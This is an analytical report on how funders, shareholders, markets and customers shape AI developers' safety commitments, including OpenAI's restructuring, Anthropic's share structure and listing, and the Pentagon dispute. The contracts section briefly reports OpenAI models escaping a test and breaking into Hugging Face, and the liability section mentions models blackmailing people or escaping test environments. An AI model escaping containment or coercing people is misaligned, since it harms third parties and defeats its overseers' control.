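The deal closed on 28 October 2025 and removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held 27% after the SoftBank round diluted its share, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company but, according to Ebrahim, still appoints every member of its board. He doubts that this amounts to much oversight, because all but one of the directors serve on both the company's board and the foundation's. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, treats the 26% stake as a loss of almost three-quarters of the foundation's control, which confuses owning shares with choosing directors.

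The directors' duties changed more clearly. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to its mission took precedence over profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the two. The attorneys general negotiated an exception for safety and security decisions, in which the directors may consider only the mission. In other decisions, the directors now have a legal duty to consider investors' interests.

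OpenAI also removed the word "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Ebrahim reads this as a sign that profit now comes first. OpenAI says it changed its words and approach to serve the same goal. The new wording suits investors, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for it.

Microsoft secured one change that directly affects the old mission. Under the previous contract, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. An independent panel must now confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 even if the panel confirms one. The nonprofit lost what was perhaps its best leverage over its largest investor.

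According to OpenAI, Microsoft in return gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. In April 2026 Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). OpenAI had made itself less dependent on one company by finding other suppliers, one of the remedies Emerson described.

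### Funders who came for safety reasons

Some people who funded AI wanted to make its development safer. Musk co-founded OpenAI partly out of concern about safety and gave it about $38 million. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding it unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit or left to start something else. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent a similar assurance. That November Brockman wrote privately that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

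Musk's threat won him assurances that he could not easily enforce. He sued in 2024 and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise to him.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, obtained a vote on OpenAI's board, which Microsoft never got for its $13 billion. In 2017 the foundation granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. He could take part in the board's decisions, but he was also a director in 2019, when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's terms. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year and later voted to dismiss Altman.

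Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long worried about AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. An investor like Tallinn can help a young company avoid depending on people who care only about returns. But it is hard to attribute any particular safety commitment to his money, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI with similar worries. His money also became a small part of Anthropic's total funding. In 2023, Amazon alone agreed to invest up to $4 billion.

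### Are developers ordinary profit-maximisers?

Some critics conclude that even safety-minded developers can keep a safety commitment only while it costs them little. To stay at the frontier, a developer needs billions of dollars and vast computing power, and those who can supply them expect a return. If the developer holds back a profitable model out of concern for the public, they can take their money and chips to a less cautious rival. A charter, they argue, offers little protection if the staff can move to another company within days, as OpenAI's staff nearly did.

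People usually reply that a developer can protect itself by taking money from people who share its mission and by limiting other investors' votes. The first protection works best early on. Musk's donations and Open Philanthropy's grant totaled $68 million, about 0.5% of what Microsoft had invested by January 2023. Funders who care about safety can shape a company's founding rules, but so far they have supplied only a small part of the money needed to stay at the frontier.

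Limiting investors' votes protects a developer from one kind of pressure, but investors can apply others. Investors in OpenAI's capped-profit company had no votes on management decisions (Fortune, 2025), so the board could dismiss Altman without asking them. Microsoft could still offer his staff jobs, and SoftBank could still attach a deadline to its money. Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can likewise outvote ordinary shareholders, but they can't make a reluctant investor join the next funding round.

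The OpenAI record nevertheless supports a narrower claim than the critics make. Investors are known to have asked for revenue, shares, a new structure and a say over directors. None of the documents discussed here shows an investor telling OpenAI to skip a safety test or release a model it considered dangerous. The closest example is a January 2023 text in which Nadella said "sooner is best" for a paid version of ChatGPT. Altman had asked for his preference and already hoped to launch the paid version that month.

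Profit and safety also overlap because customers want models that behave reliably. This holds at least until being first is worth so much that a developer will accept a larger risk. The overlap makes the critics' claim hard to test. OpenAI may have put safety ahead of profit when it slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, but a company that cared only about profit might also have waited, for fear of lawsuits and lost customers. A long, expensive delay that a major investor openly opposed would be a better test.

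Investors can also come to depend on a developer, which makes it harder for them to leave. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that it had taken on "a massive dependency" by backing OpenAI's research over its own. In 2019, though, OpenAI was the more dependent side because, by Nadella's account, nobody else was willing to fund it. OpenAI accepted Microsoft's veto that year and still needed Microsoft's permission to restructure in 2025.

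## What can shareholders and the stock market do once a developer is listed?

Microsoft could influence OpenAI partly because it could withhold its next payment. Someone who buys a listed share usually buys it from another shareholder, so the developer receives none of the money and loses nothing directly if the buyer sells again. The buyer gets a vote and any other control rights that come with the share, has a tiny influence on its price, and can sue if the company misled investors.

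Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have had public shareholders for years. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the company and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record.

### Votes at Alphabet and Meta

At Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026, shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals, four of which directly concerned AI. The results below come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that takes its vote totals from the company's 11 June filing.

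| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without Class B shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |

Class B shares carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. They make up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but 58.9% of its votes, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin alone control 52.7%. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so the estimate in the last column assumes that all Class B holders voted with the board. If some didn't, outside support was lower than estimated.

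The founders' votes limit how much support a proposal they oppose can get. Shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes on each proposal, and on this assumption 8.4 billion of them came from Class B. If every other vote had been in favour, a proposal would have received 32.4%. A proposal asking Alphabet to move to one vote per share came close, with 31.1% of all votes and an estimated 95.9% of those outside Class B.

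On the same estimate, though, none of the four AI proposals had a majority among outside shareholders either, so the founders' votes did not decide the outcome. The proposals were also modest. Three called for reports and one for a change to a committee's charter, but none called for Alphabet to change when it would delay or withhold a model. Such votes are normally advisory, so even a majority would not have bound the board.

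The ceiling also makes it harder to bring a proposal back the next year. According to the same analysis, a new proposal needs 5% support before its backers can resubmit it. At Alphabet, that means about 15% of the votes outside Class B, and the audit committee proposal got less than that.

Shareholders sometimes get part of what they want without winning a vote. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. The analysis treats this as the one case where a proposal influenced the company. That seems to overstate the proposal's influence, since Alphabet set up the committee six months before it published the ballot and may not have known about the proposal at the time.

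Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls a majority of his company's votes. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, but the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The activists had identified a risk that became very costly for shareholders, but they didn't have enough votes to make Meta address it.

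### Control of Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the offering to buyers, lists five classes of stock. The summary below draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
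| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide. If they don't reach a majority, the share's vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, and only then could public shareholders settle a contested question. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the prospectus's statement that Class A buyers cannot change a result "regardless of how they vote".

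Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors, but it doesn't set strategy and can't dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought a planned release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to stop it, or replace them with people who would. Whether they would do so depends on who they are. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a governance body, and Anthropic's choice of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee fits that view.

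If he is also right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the trust is independent only as long as they don't unite against it. Employees vote on special matters through their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI makes such an alliance easy to imagine.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the founders' control ends and Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide general matters, while the trust would keep its right to appoint directors. Even then, shareholders could not quickly replace the directors they elect, because the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters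 report.

At most listed companies, managers who ignore shareholders eventually risk a takeover, because a low share price lets a buyer acquire the company cheaply and replace them. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This protects Anthropic's safety commitments from shareholders who want faster releases, but it protects the founders just as well from shareholders who want more caution.

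Delaware law gives shareholders one legal way to challenge how Anthropic balances profit and mission. Those who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for failing to weigh its public purpose. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. At Anthropic's valuation at the end of November, a 2% stake would have cost about $28 billion, so the listing made many more people eligible to sue. Such a suit may be hard to win, because directors meet their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that some sensible person could approve.

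Investors had the most leverage over these terms just before the listing, when Anthropic wanted their money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some of them to discount the stock. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. Yet it sold more shares than planned, at a price above the advertised range of $70 to $78. Investors may have paid less than they would have for an ordinary company with the same business, but demand was too strong for reluctant investors to force a change in the structure.

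### The share price

Shareholders in a listed company can exit by selling their shares, and enough selling lowers the price. A lower price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing shares and makes shares less useful for paying staff. It also reduces the wealth of company leaders who own shares. Each of Anthropic's co-founders held more than 240 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A one-dollar change in the price therefore changes each founder's wealth on paper by about $240 million. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which may weaken their incentive to keep the price up.

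Anthropic will not need to sell more shares soon. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and it raised about $79 billion by selling new shares in November. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it may well have to sell more shares eventually, and its share price would then matter a great deal.

The first large market reaction to the idea of slower development came on Monday 14 September, after the weekend when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman endorsed it. OpenAI was not listed, but investors could sell shares in SoftBank, one of its largest backers. SoftBank fell by as much as 13% that day during a wider sell-off in AI shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*) and closed 10.7% down (Mint, *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*).

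The headlines of Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) and ABC News' *Asian shares mixed, SoftBank shares plunge after calls to slow AI industry* (2026) linked the fall to the weekend's statements. Mint gives other possible reasons, including SoftBank's growing debt, stronger competition in AI, recent security breaches and the prospect that OpenAI would postpone its own listing. SoftBank was borrowing billions of dollars against its stake in OpenAI at the time, so anything that lowered OpenAI's expected value hurt SoftBank both as an investor and as a borrower.

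SoftBank's shares had already dropped about 13% in a day in June on reports that OpenAI might put off its listing until 2027, according to National Herald's *SoftBank shares tumble on reports of possible delay to OpenAI IPO*. OpenAI's advisers were worried that volatile technology stocks would weaken demand for its shares, and the reports did not involve safety. A shareholder waiting to be repaid dislikes delay whatever the cause, so the September fall is weak evidence that investors object to safety measures themselves.

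By contrast, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. That day, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay, of at least six weeks, could be extended.

Along with the delay, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei wanted a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor, and Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. Most of the known pressure for such steps came from people other than shareholders. A coalition organised by the Center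 for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of the listing.

The delay counts against Mowshowitz's earlier conclusion that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but it is a small test, since six weeks sets a developer back far less than an open-ended pause. Amodei still called the delay "substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

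It is tempting to read the jump in the share price as applause from investors, but a good deal else happened that day:

- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* notes.
- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown.
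- Investors were speculating that Anthropic's revenue in November had beaten expectations, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report.

The timing of the rise suggests that the delay was not the only cause. Anthropic's shares had closed at $91.88 on the previous Friday and opened at $96.71 after the announcement, a gain of about 5% that already included any effect of the encryption rumours. Two-thirds of the day's rise came later, although traders had known about the delay since the morning. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German report, concludes that an outsider cannot tell which factor was decisive.

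To measure an announcement's effect, economists usually compare a share's move with how it would normally have moved that day, given the wider market and the share's own volatility. Anthropic had traded for only six days before 30 November, too few to establish what was normal. In that time its price ranged from $111.50 at the first trade to a low of $73.85, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). On 3 December, when Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its main index, the shares rose another 8.3%.

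Even a clean measurement of the share price reaction would not show why investors reacted as they did. They might have welcomed the delay because they expected fewer accidents, because they thought a cautious company would get on better with regulators, or because they inferred that Anthropic's current products were strong enough to sustain the company for longer. Managers also could not learn from the share price whether shareholders would have accepted a six-month delay.

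Whatever caused the rise, Amodei saw that he could announce a delay without an immediate fall in the shares. In terms of the p × L rule, he and other chief executives may now expect a smaller loss from the next delay. They could be wrong, and after a sharp fall following some future delay, they could just as easily come to expect a larger loss on equally weak evidence.

### Liability for statements about safety

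Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over what it told them. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the filing misstated an important fact or omitted a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, investors normally rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove intent or severe recklessness.

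If a developer's prospectus states that an outside evaluator tests every model before release, but managers know that two models were released untested, an investor could sue over the false statement of fact. The investor would have a much weaker case if the prospectus said only that the company was "deeply committed to safety". Courts call such language puffery and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it.

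The risk factors in a prospectus list what could go wrong. They usually protect the company, because investors can't easily claim that it misled them about a risk it disclosed. Anthropic's list runs from cyberattacks to possible blackmail by uncontrolled models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. But a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had discovered a flaw that exposed user data on its social network, Google+. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer would invite a similar claim if it warned that its models "could" escape from a test environment when one already had.

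If a false statement about safety came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to half the offering price, the buyers of all 980 million shares could claim up to about $41 billion. Anthropic could reduce the amount by showing that something else had caused the fall, which might not be hard because the share price is so volatile.

These claims compensate only investors. If a model harmed thousands of people but the share price didn't fall, shareholders would have no loss to recover. They would also have no claim if the price collapsed but the company had never said anything misleading. The law therefore gives a developer a reason to describe its safety work accurately, but not necessarily to do that work well.

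It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are less likely than specific commitments to turn out false. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Fear of lawsuits may not be the only reason, since a company selling shares also wants to look like a sound and fairly normal investment.

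Listing could strengthen or weaken the safety commitments a developer has already published. Securities law punishes companies whose conduct doesn't match what they tell investors, so a listed company that keeps telling investors it follows its frontier safety framework has a new reason to follow it. But if following the framework becomes too expensive, the company can make its statement true again by publishing a weaker one.

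Disclosure can also make a commitment easier to keep. Anthropic had warned buyers that its mission might cause it to delay or give up opportunities, and 11 days after the listing it delayed a model. Shareholders therefore had little reason to complain that the company had hidden its priorities.

Anthropic has also made more precise promises since it listed. An outsider with access to the company could check whether training started before January, and whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. But Anthropic presents the 14-day wait as a trial, so it could drop the wait later without breaking its word.

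## What can companies and consumers who buy AI demand?

A customer who cancels reduces the developer's revenue, while a shareholder who sells a listed share takes no money from it. Most of that revenue comes from businesses. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic earned 74% of its revenue from about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, at roughly $230 each. One large company can therefore get a developer's attention by itself, while consumers have to act in very large numbers.

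### What business buyers can put in a contract

A large company usually sends a new supplier a security questionnaire before signing a contract. The questionnaire may contain hundreds of questions about how the supplier encrypts data, which employees can see it and what happened in past breaches. The buyer has the most leverage at this stage because it has not yet built anything on the supplier's AI model.

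The contract then makes some of the answers binding. Data clauses typically forbid the developer to train models on the customer's data and set a date for deleting it. Incident clauses give the developer a deadline for reporting a breach. Audit clauses entitle the customer to see an independent auditor's report or, more rarely, to send its own inspectors. Indemnity clauses require the developer to cover the customer's losses if somebody else sues, most often over copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers copyright indemnities in late 2023.

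These clauses mostly protect the buyer itself. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, a bank whose contract covers only breaches of its own data would have no right to hear about it. The bank could ask for a clause covering any serious incident in testing, but it would need a reason to care about incidents that hurt someone else.

A buyer that can't get the terms it wants can switch developers. Sacra notes that many companies use OpenAI and Anthropic side by side and shift work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. Its reason was competition, not safety, but the move shows that a business can carry out a threat to leave.

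Other companies would find it harder to leave. In a poll of 500 US executives, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut it off tomorrow, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Zapier, which ran the poll, sells software that connects applications, so it benefits if buyers worry about relying on one supplier. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises Anthropic's customers to resist long-term contracts. Following that advice also keeps a buyer's threat to leave credible.

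### How much the largest customers are worth

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In 2025, the two largest accounted for 12% each. The averages below are calculated from these shares and Sacra's third-quarter figure.

| Period | Revenue | Largest customers | Average for each | Average per month |
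| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Two, with 24% | $551 million | $46 million |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Five, with 25% | $1.66 billion | $185 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Five, with 21% | $712 million | $237 million |

Anthropic's largest customers are spending far more than they did in 2025, but each makes up a smaller share of its revenue because the rest of its revenue has grown even faster.

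If an average top-five customer had left at the end of September, Anthropic would have lost about $712 million in revenue a quarter. Its quarterly revenue had just risen by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, and growth at that pace would have made up the loss in about 12 days. The effect on profit could have been more serious. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Losing the customer would have more than doubled that loss if Anthropic could neither cut its costs nor resell the capacity.

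Anthropic could probably have resold the capacity, since it was buying expensive short-term computing power at the time. If it replaced 75% of the revenue, as in the earlier example, losing the customer would cost it about $178 million a quarter (L). Under the p × L rule, a 50% chance of that loss would justify spending up to $89 million a quarter to keep the customer. That would cover the cost of a lot of extra testing, but probably not of a long delay to a major model.

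Large customers can also leave quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reports that this was also true of its two largest customers in 2025. At the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months. Its commitments to buy computing power are far larger and run for years. Several large customers acting together could therefore seriously damage Anthropic before it could reduce its costs.

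Customers have a harder time acting together when they don't deal with Anthropic directly. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through Amazon and Google, which bill customers on its behalf, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A company that buys Claude this way may do much of its negotiating with Amazon or Google.

### What buyers ask for

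Buyers mostly want AI that is affordable, dependable and safe for their own data. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described rising costs as a possible weak point in Anthropic's business. Charles Radclyffe, who runs a software company, told ITPro that buyers should ask AI suppliers about their dependence on other companies and how much notice they give before major model changes.

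Official procurement rules have a similar emphasis. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-22, on how federal agencies should buy AI. It addresses privacy, data ownership and the risk of being locked in to one supplier, and it bars suppliers from training their models on agencies' non-public data without consent. None of these terms concerns when a developer should hold back a dangerous model. Most commercial contracts are private, so some buyers may well ask for more than the public guidance suggests.

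Buyers have a reason not to demand precautions against a catastrophe, since most of the harm would fall on other people, while the precautions would mean somewhat higher prices or later releases for buyers. They also can't easily judge whether a developer's tests for biological or cyber risks are any good, though they could ask for an outside evaluator's report.

Some ordinary customer demands also reduce larger risks. A developer that limits which employees and programs can access customers' data may use the same controls to stop thieves from copying its models. Businesses also don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or ignores instructions, so they have a direct interest in solving some of the problems that worry safety researchers.

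The demand for dependable service can also work against a safety commitment. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models, and it could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens of Avantra, a software company, told ITPro that teams without a backup had to scramble. Customers would face much the same disruption if a developer withdrew a model because it had discovered a danger. Those who want to avoid another interruption might insist on, say, 90 days' notice before a withdrawal. Unless the contract made an exception for safety emergencies, the developer would have to choose between breaking the contract and leaving a dangerous model in use.

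### Customers who lose from restraint

Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some start-ups building on the two developers' models were unhappy when the developers pledged in September 2026 to slow development. A start-up may design a product around a model it expects in six months, and it can run out of money if the model is late. Other customers might welcome a slower pace because it would give Anthropic less opportunity to copy their products, as it had arguably done to Spellbook.

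No start-up is known to have obtained a faster release by complaining. Anthropic later postponed training its next model on 30 November, so the start-ups' concern evidently did not prevent that delay. Their concern could still matter if enough of them move to a developer that has made no such pledge.

Customers can make restraint expensive for a developer without demanding anything. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. If all of them left when Anthropic enforced its rules, it would lose at least as much revenue as it gets from an average customer among its five largest. Some would presumably change their behaviour and stay, and some had broken commercial rules that have little to do with safety. But Anthropic still has a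 financial reason to overlook violations.

### The reaction to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Many people feared that the agreement left room for mass surveillance of Americans, and some called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which come from the app-data company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store a month earlier, reached first place the same day.

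These are large percentage changes from bases that may have been small, and ChatGPT's use fell much less. Its daily users in the US dropped 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Lee puts the decline from the previous week at only 2%. Worldwide, its daily users rose 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also about 60 times as large as Claude's, so a small share of its users switching could have increased Claude's audience by a large percentage. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear, and Lee's data end on 3 March, too early to measure it.

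QuitGPT, the group organising the boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants in early March, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The figure included people who had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared the news. Even if all of them had been users who left, they would have made up about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. In June the group claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), which may reflect a narrower count. By August ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

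The agreement did change. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms, reproduced in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), that forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

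Without the added wording, the government could have bought location or browsing data and analysed it with OpenAI's models. But the wording covers only "intentional" surveillance, and outsiders have no obvious way to check what happens on a classified system. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's confused public statements that week had raised further doubts about how far it would go along with the government.

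Consumers deserve some credit for the new terms, though how much is uncertain. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the change followed a "widespread backlash" and that Altman had asked the Pentagon to reopen the contract. The parties had not yet formally signed the new wording. Altman told employees that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He faced public critics and worried staff as well as angry users, and he acted before anyone could know how many subscribers would leave for good. The damage to OpenAI's reputation probably mattered more than the lost subscriptions. The new terms did not satisfy everyone, since uninstalls rose by another 8% the next day.

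### Boycotts in other industries

Researchers can measure a boycott's effect better when they have months of sales data. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, an American food company, praised President Trump, and critics called for a boycott while supporters urged people to buy more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023) that Goya's sales rose by 22%, although calls for the boycott dominated social media. The increase disappeared within three weeks. If ChatGPT followed the same pattern, the uninstalls of early March would be a poor guide to its revenue by April, and the number of people who shared news of the boycott would be a worse one.

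Longer campaigns have achieved more. In the 1990s activists in rich countries pressed Nike, Adidas and Reebok over low pay at the Indonesian factories that made their goods. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared targeted factories with others and found that the campaign substantially raised real wages. They found no significant effect on employment, although profits fell and smaller factories became more likely to close.

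The anti-sweatshop activists kept up their pressure for years and asked for something a worker could confirm from a payslip. OpenAI's critics got new wording within three days, but nobody outside the Pentagon and OpenAI can tell whether it has changed how the military uses the models.

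## What happened when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as an ordinary disagreement between buyer and seller over contract terms. When Anthropic refused to drop its usage limits, the Pentagon also tried to stop other organisations from dealing with it.

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a 59-page ruling in which Judge Rita Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic on 27 August. She drew on emails between the two sides, sworn statements and the Pentagon's files.

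### The contract and the two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding).

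Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't alter it or switch it off. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. The limits could still have had some effect, since officials who ignored them would have been breaking a contract.

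In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, an objection that a better model would resolve. He also argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, which would still be a problem with a better model.

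On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have undercut a department-wide policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Using the Act would imply that national security required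 Claude, even though the designation would treat its maker as too dangerous to deal with.

Two days later Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The sanctions

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

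Federal agencies complied. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within days.

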